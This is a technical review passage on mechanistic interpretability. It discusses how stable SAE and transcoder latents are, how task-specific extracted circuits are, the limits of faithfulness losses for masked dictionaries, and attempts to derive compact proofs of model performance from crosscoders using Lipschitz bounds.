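Other studies differ on how many latents are stable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a large stable group in SAEs alongside an unstable one that more training does not remove. It also covers SAEs trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and concludes that a latent can have a plausible explanation without being reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski found far less stability in transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a latent as stable only if both its encoder and decoder vectors matched across seeds with a cosine similarity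 above 0.7. About 9,800 latents met this criterion in a transcoder with 32,000, but only 22,000, or about 2 per cent, did in one with a million. Roughly half to three quarters of the stable latents were close copies of neurons.

A possible reason is that many of the other latents changed little during training. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, the encoder vectors of latents that didn't resemble neurons had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, compared with nearly zero for latents that did. An unstable latent may still respond to something real, but its exact direction, and therefore its virtual weights, would partly depend on its random starting values.

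### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A circuit can be necessary for a task without revealing much about it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five language models for six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10 per cent of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consists of the units kept for at least half of its examples.

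The measure of consistency is the share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost from deleting a task's own circuit minus the average accuracy lost from deleting the other tasks' circuits. The table gives results for two attribution methods, integrated gradients and relevance patching.

| Units | Method | Median consistency (%) | Specificity gap (points) |
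|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5 | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks differ little between examples of the same task, but they also differ little between tasks, so deleting one task's circuit harms other tasks almost as much as it harms that task. Neuron circuits are specific to their task but vary greatly between examples. In the one model tested, Gemma-2-2B, circuits of SAE latents were only slightly more consistent between examples than neuron circuits and about equally task-specific.

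A circuit can also reflect the attribution method more than the task. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared an average of 23 per cent of their combined units. The circuits that integrated gradients gave for two different tasks shared 56 per cent.

### What the faithfulness loss misses

Nobody has applied these tests to masked dictionaries, so what follows about them is inference. The masks have to work on a large and varied collection of text, whereas Drori's pruned circuits were fitted to narrow tasks. The masks are therefore less likely to depend on a rule that works only on opposite-gender prompts. Fixed connections also remove the need to choose an attribution method. But different latents are active on each text, so two examples of the same task may still use different connections from the fixed list.

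Drori's faithfulness loss trains the masked pass to match the vanilla pass, so it can't penalize an error that both passes share. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* relies on two properties to keep the vanilla pass close to the model: the transcoder has only one hidden layer, and it reads real activations. The CLT for the XOR network had both properties and still skipped a step in the network's computation.

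The penalty on connections may even encourage such shortcuts. In the XOR network, a faithful second-layer latent needs four connections, one to each of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. The shortcut needs none, because first-layer latents read the inputs through the unmasked embedding term, which C doesn't count. The unfaithful circuit would have perfect reconstruction, perfect agreement between the two passes and the lowest possible C.

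A language model can't collapse this far because, in Pythia, the first-layer CLT receives information only about the current token, and information about other tokens has to arrive through attention. Later steps could still merge. The warning sign from GPT-2, an unusually large number of active latents in the first layer, would not appear in Drori's dictionaries, because TopK allows each dictionary the same number. Detecting a merge would instead require comparing how much each layer contributes to the output, with per-layer transcoders as a reference.

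Closing a connection assumes that the upstream latent's effect on the downstream latent can be ignored, but it doesn't establish that the two are independent in the original model. In the vanilla pass, each latent is computed from the whole residual stream. If an upstream latent has activation 3 and a virtual weight of 0.1 to a downstream latent, removing its contribution from the stream lowers the downstream pre-activation by 0.3, even if the mask has closed the connection.

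### How one could test a fixed mask

Reopening closed connections would test that claim. Suppose the masks have closed two connections that usually contribute 0.5 and −0.5 to the same latent. These contributions usually cancel, so training would do little to reopen either connection. But reopening only one would raise or lower the latent's pre-activation by 0.5. A robust set of masks would give nearly the same reconstructions when random subsets of the closed connections reopen. An adversary could then search for harmful subsets, though it should have to choose one subset for a whole batch, as with the weight decomposition.

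Interventions on the original model would test the open connections. One could remove an upstream latent's contribution from the model's activations, run the rest of the model, and check whether the downstream changes follow the paths in the mask. Because small changes can alter which latents TopK selects, the comparison should use pre-activations or apply the selection again. It should also include the model's next-token predictions, since Li found that more accurate predictions of latents could coincide with less accurate predictions of the output.

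Testing on unfamiliar text is simpler. Drori trained on the Pile, which includes code, so one could leave code out of training and compare the masked pass with the original model on code. A circuit that matches the model only on the training text would probably fall further behind the vanilla dictionaries on code than on the training text. Judging by the names task, it would also help to write some of the new texts by hand, so that two rules that agree on ordinary text give different answers.

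Training the dictionaries with several seeds would show how much of a mask reflects the model rather than the training run. Comparing masks entry by entry would be too strict if most latents have no single counterpart in another run. Suppose each latent in one run corresponds to a combination of three in another. One connection in the first run could then correspond to nine in the second, and the two runs could describe the same computation with very different values of C. It would be better to translate one run's masked virtual weights into the other's latents, as Li did with derivatives, and measure how much is preserved. If little is, the short lists of inputs would reflect the particular training run more than Pythia.

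## Proving how much of a model the features explain

An empirical test of faithfulness covers only the texts and interventions that someone tries, while a proof can cover every case. Its length also gives some evidence of how good the explanation behind it is. Anyone can prove how accurate a model is on a finite set of inputs by running it on all of them, without understanding how it works. Someone who does understand the model should be able to write a shorter proof, because one argument can cover many inputs.

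In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each proof combines a program, which computes a minimum accuracy from a model's weights, with a mathematical argument that the computed minimum is valid whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so they measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, which excludes the time spent finding the explanation.

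| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Also use how attention depends on the numbers | 2 million | 70.2 |

The second proof relies on the model having a single attention head and no MLP. If such a model is right on certain simpler sequences, it must be right on the more complicated ones built from the same numbers. The third proof also uses the finding that the head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of which number comes last. Among proofs of the same length, models that followed this rule more closely tended to have better guarantees. A proof therefore tests the proposed mechanism as well as the output. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and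 simplicity together.

The main obstacle was noise. The rule accounts for one component of the attention scores that is about 620 times as large as the next. But the shortest proofs save operations by not multiplying out the matrices that produce the scores. Simplifying each matrix separately requires assuming that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error estimate was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee vacuous, no better than "accuracy is at least zero".

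### From a crosscoder to a proof

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one small task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, published in June 2026, outlines how to derive one from a dictionary instead. It uses crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder reads the activations $a^l$ of many layers at once and reconstructs all of them from one set of latents:

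$$u = \sigma\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\,a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\,u$$

A crosscoder latent, unlike a CLT latent, has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for every layer, so its single activation describes a feature throughout the model.

The proof starts from a record of the latent activations $u$ on every token. It then has to show that the decoded vectors $\hat a^l$ stay close to the model's real activations. Let $f^l$ be the function that layer $l$ computes, and suppose that the error before this layer is at most $\varepsilon^{l-1}$. Then

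$$\|a^l-\hat a^l\| \;\le\; K^l\,\varepsilon^{l-1} + \big\|f^l(\hat a^{l-1})-\hat a^l\big\|$$

$K^l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The first term is the old error after stretching. The second is new error, which arises if the layer doesn't map one reconstruction exactly to the next.

Calculating the new error exactly would mean running the layer on every token, which saves nothing. The proof therefore approximates the layer's output by a sum of functions $g^l_v(u_v)$, each describing the layer's response to latent $v$ alone:

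$$\big\|f^l(\hat a^{l-1})-\hat a^l\big\| \;\le\; \underbrace{\Big\|f^l(\hat a^{l-1})-\sum_v g^l_v(u_v)\Big\|}_{\text{interaction}} + \underbrace{\Big\|\sum_v g^l_v(u_v)-\hat a^l\Big\|}_{\text{single features}}$$

The single-feature part takes little computation per token because a function of one number can be tabulated in advance. The interaction part is large if the layer's response to several latents together differs from its response to each alone.

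Here is the bound for two layers, with invented numbers:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error coming in | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Lipschitz constant | 2 | 3 |
| Error after stretching | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Single-feature error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Interaction error | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Error going out | 0.40 | 1.50 |

If the last decoded vector is 0.2 from the correct answer, the model's output is at most 1.7 from that answer. Most of the 1.7 comes from stretching. Removing layer 1's interaction error would lower the final bound by 0.45, while removing layer 2's larger interaction error would lower it by only 0.25.

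### Interactions at one neuron

For an MLP layer, the paper gives the interaction error explicitly. Latent $j$ contributes $u_j c_{kj}$ to the input of neuron $k$, where $c_{kj}$ is the virtual weight from the latent to the neuron. The latent with the largest absolute contribution is dominant, and the approximation ignores the rest. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so ignoring latent $j$ causes an error of at most $|u_j c_{kj}|$ at the neuron. The neuron then writes to the residual stream along its output vector $w_{\text{out},k}$, which gives the interaction measure between the dominant latent $i$ and another latent $j$:

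$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\|w_{\text{out},k}\|}{N}\,\big|u_j\,c_{kj}\big|$$

$N$ is a typical size of the residual stream, included so that layers can be compared.

Suppose three latents contribute 2.0, 0.3 and −0.2 to a neuron with no bias. The neuron's true output is 2.1, and the dominant latent alone gives 2.0, so the actual error is 0.1. The bound on the error is 0.5, because it adds the absolute values of the other two contributions and ignores their cancellation. The absolute values of all three contributions add up to 2.5, and the dominant latent accounts for 80 per cent of that.

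### Training for one dominant feature

The researchers also used this quantity as a training penalty. They added to a crosscoder's reconstruction loss the average absolute contribution of the non-dominant latents, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. Their main model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. The crosscoder had 1,536 latents, with about 20 active per token, and covered 17 places in the model's four layers.

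Without the penalty, the dominant latent supplied an average of 30 per cent of a neuron's input. The penalty raised this to 60 per cent with practically no increase in reconstruction loss. At $\lambda = 2000$, it raised the average to 92 per cent, but reconstruction loss increased by 25 per cent. The trade-off looked similar in Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

The researchers tested whether the dominant latents account for the computation by deleting all the others at each neuron in the second layer and measuring the language model's loss. Their fidelity score is 1 if the loss matches the original model's and 0 if it is as high as when the layer's contribution is set to zero. At $\lambda = 200$, the dominant latents alone kept 63 per cent of the fidelity of the full reconstruction, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. Different neurons can have different dominant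 latents, so this doesn't mean that one latent per token is enough.

Stronger penalties reduced fidelity more than they raised reconstruction loss. At $\lambda = 1000$, reconstruction loss was only about 20 per cent higher, but the full reconstruction had lost half its fidelity in the second layer. The 92 per cent figure probably comes with an even larger loss. Fidelity fell with depth in all the crosscoders, from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, even with every latent kept.

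The penalty didn't seem to make individual latents harder to describe. A language model's descriptions correctly identified 88 per cent of strongly activating examples and 92 per cent of inactive ones, compared with 90 and 91 per cent without the penalty. However, this test can't rule out that the crosscoder avoided interactions by learning composite latents such as "red triangle". In the extreme case, a crosscoder could have one latent for every possible input. No latents would interact and every layer's reconstruction could be perfect, but the proof would be as long as one that runs the model on every input. A high dominant share is therefore informative only if the number of latents is limited.

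A second experiment suggests that the penalty can't simplify every computation. The researchers applied it to a one-layer transformer that does modular addition, in which each neuron is known to combine at least a sine and a cosine component. Reconstruction broke down once the dominant share passed 60 per cent. Both components matter, and no single latent can replace them.

### Why the whole-model bound says nothing

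The bounds are informative for a single MLP layer, but *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports that they are vacuous for a whole model. The paper has no finished bound for attention and none for layernorm. Even if it had both, the Lipschitz constants would multiply across layers. With a constant of 3 at each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.1 would grow to about 5,900, not counting the error each layer adds.

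Lipschitz bounds for real transformers can be far larger. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the weights of 145-million-parameter transformers throughout training. A model with a total Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21 per cent of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4 per cent for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model required a bound of $10^{264}$. The largest activation in the model with that bound was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so its usual behaviour is far from the worst case the bound allows.

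Attention also complicates the proof. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because the bound grows with the inputs' size and the sequence length. The crosscoder proof could use a local constant, which only has to hold for vectors close to the reconstruction. But that region expands as the error grows from layer to layer.

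The proof may not even be short. Gross and Agrawal (2025), in *Measuring Nonlinear Feature Interactions in Sparse Crosscoders*, estimate that its length grows as

$$k\,v\,T + n^2 F, \qquad\text{against}\qquad T F$$

for running the model on every token. Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $F$ the cost of running the model on one token, $k$ the number of active latents, $v$ the vocabulary size and $n$ the number of latents. The $n^2$ comes from checking every pair of latents for interactions. With 1,536 latents, that term costs about as much as 2.4 million runs. With 49,152 latents, the total in Drori's twelve dictionaries, it would cost as much as 2.4 billion, twelve times the number of tokens Drori trained on. In an interview with Filan (2025), *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross conceded that the crosscoder might not save any computation.

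### Few features now or few features always

The interaction penalty picks the dominant latent separately for every neuron and token. Like the penalty in Jacobian SAEs, it therefore encourages the use of few features on each input but, unlike Drori's masks, doesn't limit the list of features used across all text.

Suppose a neuron responds to 200 narrow latents that are never active together. Each is dominant whenever it is active, so the dominant share is always 100 per cent, but the neuron's fixed list has 200 entries. The penalised crosscoder has latents that could cause this. One responds to the comma after "Once upon a time" and another to the comma after "One day", and their cosine similarity is 0.9992. Anything downstream that needs to recognise a comma would have to read both. (Ordinary dictionaries split features too, so the penalty may not be the cause.)

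In the opposite case, a neuron always reads the same two latents in roughly equal amounts, so its fixed list has only two entries but its dominant share is about 50 per cent. The neurons in the modular addition model may be like this.

The difference also matters for the proof, because the tables of single-feature responses save work only if $g^l_v$ depends on nothing but $u_v$. If the dominant latent changes from token to token, the response credited to $v$ also depends on which other latents are active. The researchers acknowledge that they chose dominance per token because it gives a more sensitive measure. They expect the proof could be extended to cover this case, since dominance patterns are correlated between tokens.

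### Could fixed connections shorten the proof?

Nobody has written a proof of this kind for a dictionary with fixed connections, so the reasons to try it are inferred from how the two methods work. The most obvious reduction would be in the $n^2$ term. With 1,536 latents, any of about 1.2 million pairs could feed into a given neuron. If the neuron could take input from only ten known latents, the verifier would have 45 pairs to check. It would have 4,950 with 100 inputs, and 14,196 with the 169 inputs of Drori's "of" latent. These pairs would be the same for every text, so the verifier would need to check them only once.

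Fixed lists would also help to group inputs. In the interview, Gross describes the first step of a proof as dividing the model's inputs into cases, each containing inputs that the model treats alike. If a latent can depend on only ten earlier features, there are at most 1,024 combinations of active and inactive features, and each combination could be one case, with a range for the activations. With 100 earlier features, there are about 10^30 possible combinations, although far fewer would occur in real text.

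Gross told Filan that most work on SAE circuits doesn't shorten proofs because it identifies which features are connected but not how to compute one from another. Drori's masked pass does compute features from earlier ones, which is another advantage of masked dictionaries.

All these savings apply to the masked dictionaries, but the theorem must be about the original model. Several errors would have to shrink to connect the two. One comes from the connections that the mask closes, which still exist in the original model. Forty omitted contributions of 0.02 with random signs typically add up to about 0.13, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 0.8. Calculating the true total for every token would require the computation that the mask was supposed to save.

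The dictionaries' reconstruction error, which stayed high in Drori's experiment, would also have to be much smaller, because every later layer can amplify it. Training makes the difference between each MLP and the transcoder latents that replace it small on average over real activations, but the proof requires a bound on this difference for every vector that the accumulated error allows. Drori's masks apply only to connections between latents, so the shorter lists of pairs at each neuron would help with this step only if someone also masked the connections from latents to neurons.

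Attention and layernorm would need separate bounds. A proof could record the values that the masked pass takes from the original model, but they would still need checking, and recalculating every attention pattern would undo much of the reduction in computation.

A weaker guarantee would avoid some of these problems. Gross and Agrawal suggest bounds that hold on average if the features are independent, which would need a number of model runs proportional to $n$ instead of $n^2$. The small omitted contributions could mostly cancel in such a bound, but it would understate the error wherever they share a sign.

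The other option is to change the model until the closed connections really are zero, and some evidence suggests that this makes verification easier. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) found that making a network's weights sparse was enough to make some intractable verification problems tractable. Training the network so that more of its ReLUs stayed either on or off under small input changes made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. These proofs concern resistance to small input changes, not average performance on a body of text. Because the zeros are in the network itself, the result supports weight-sparse models more directly than masked dictionaries.

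Gross doesn't expect useful proofs about deployed models as they are now, but sees no fundamental obstacle if developers are willing to retrain a model to match a partial interpretation of it. Even then, Gross thinks the effort would be worthwhile only where the stakes are extremely high.
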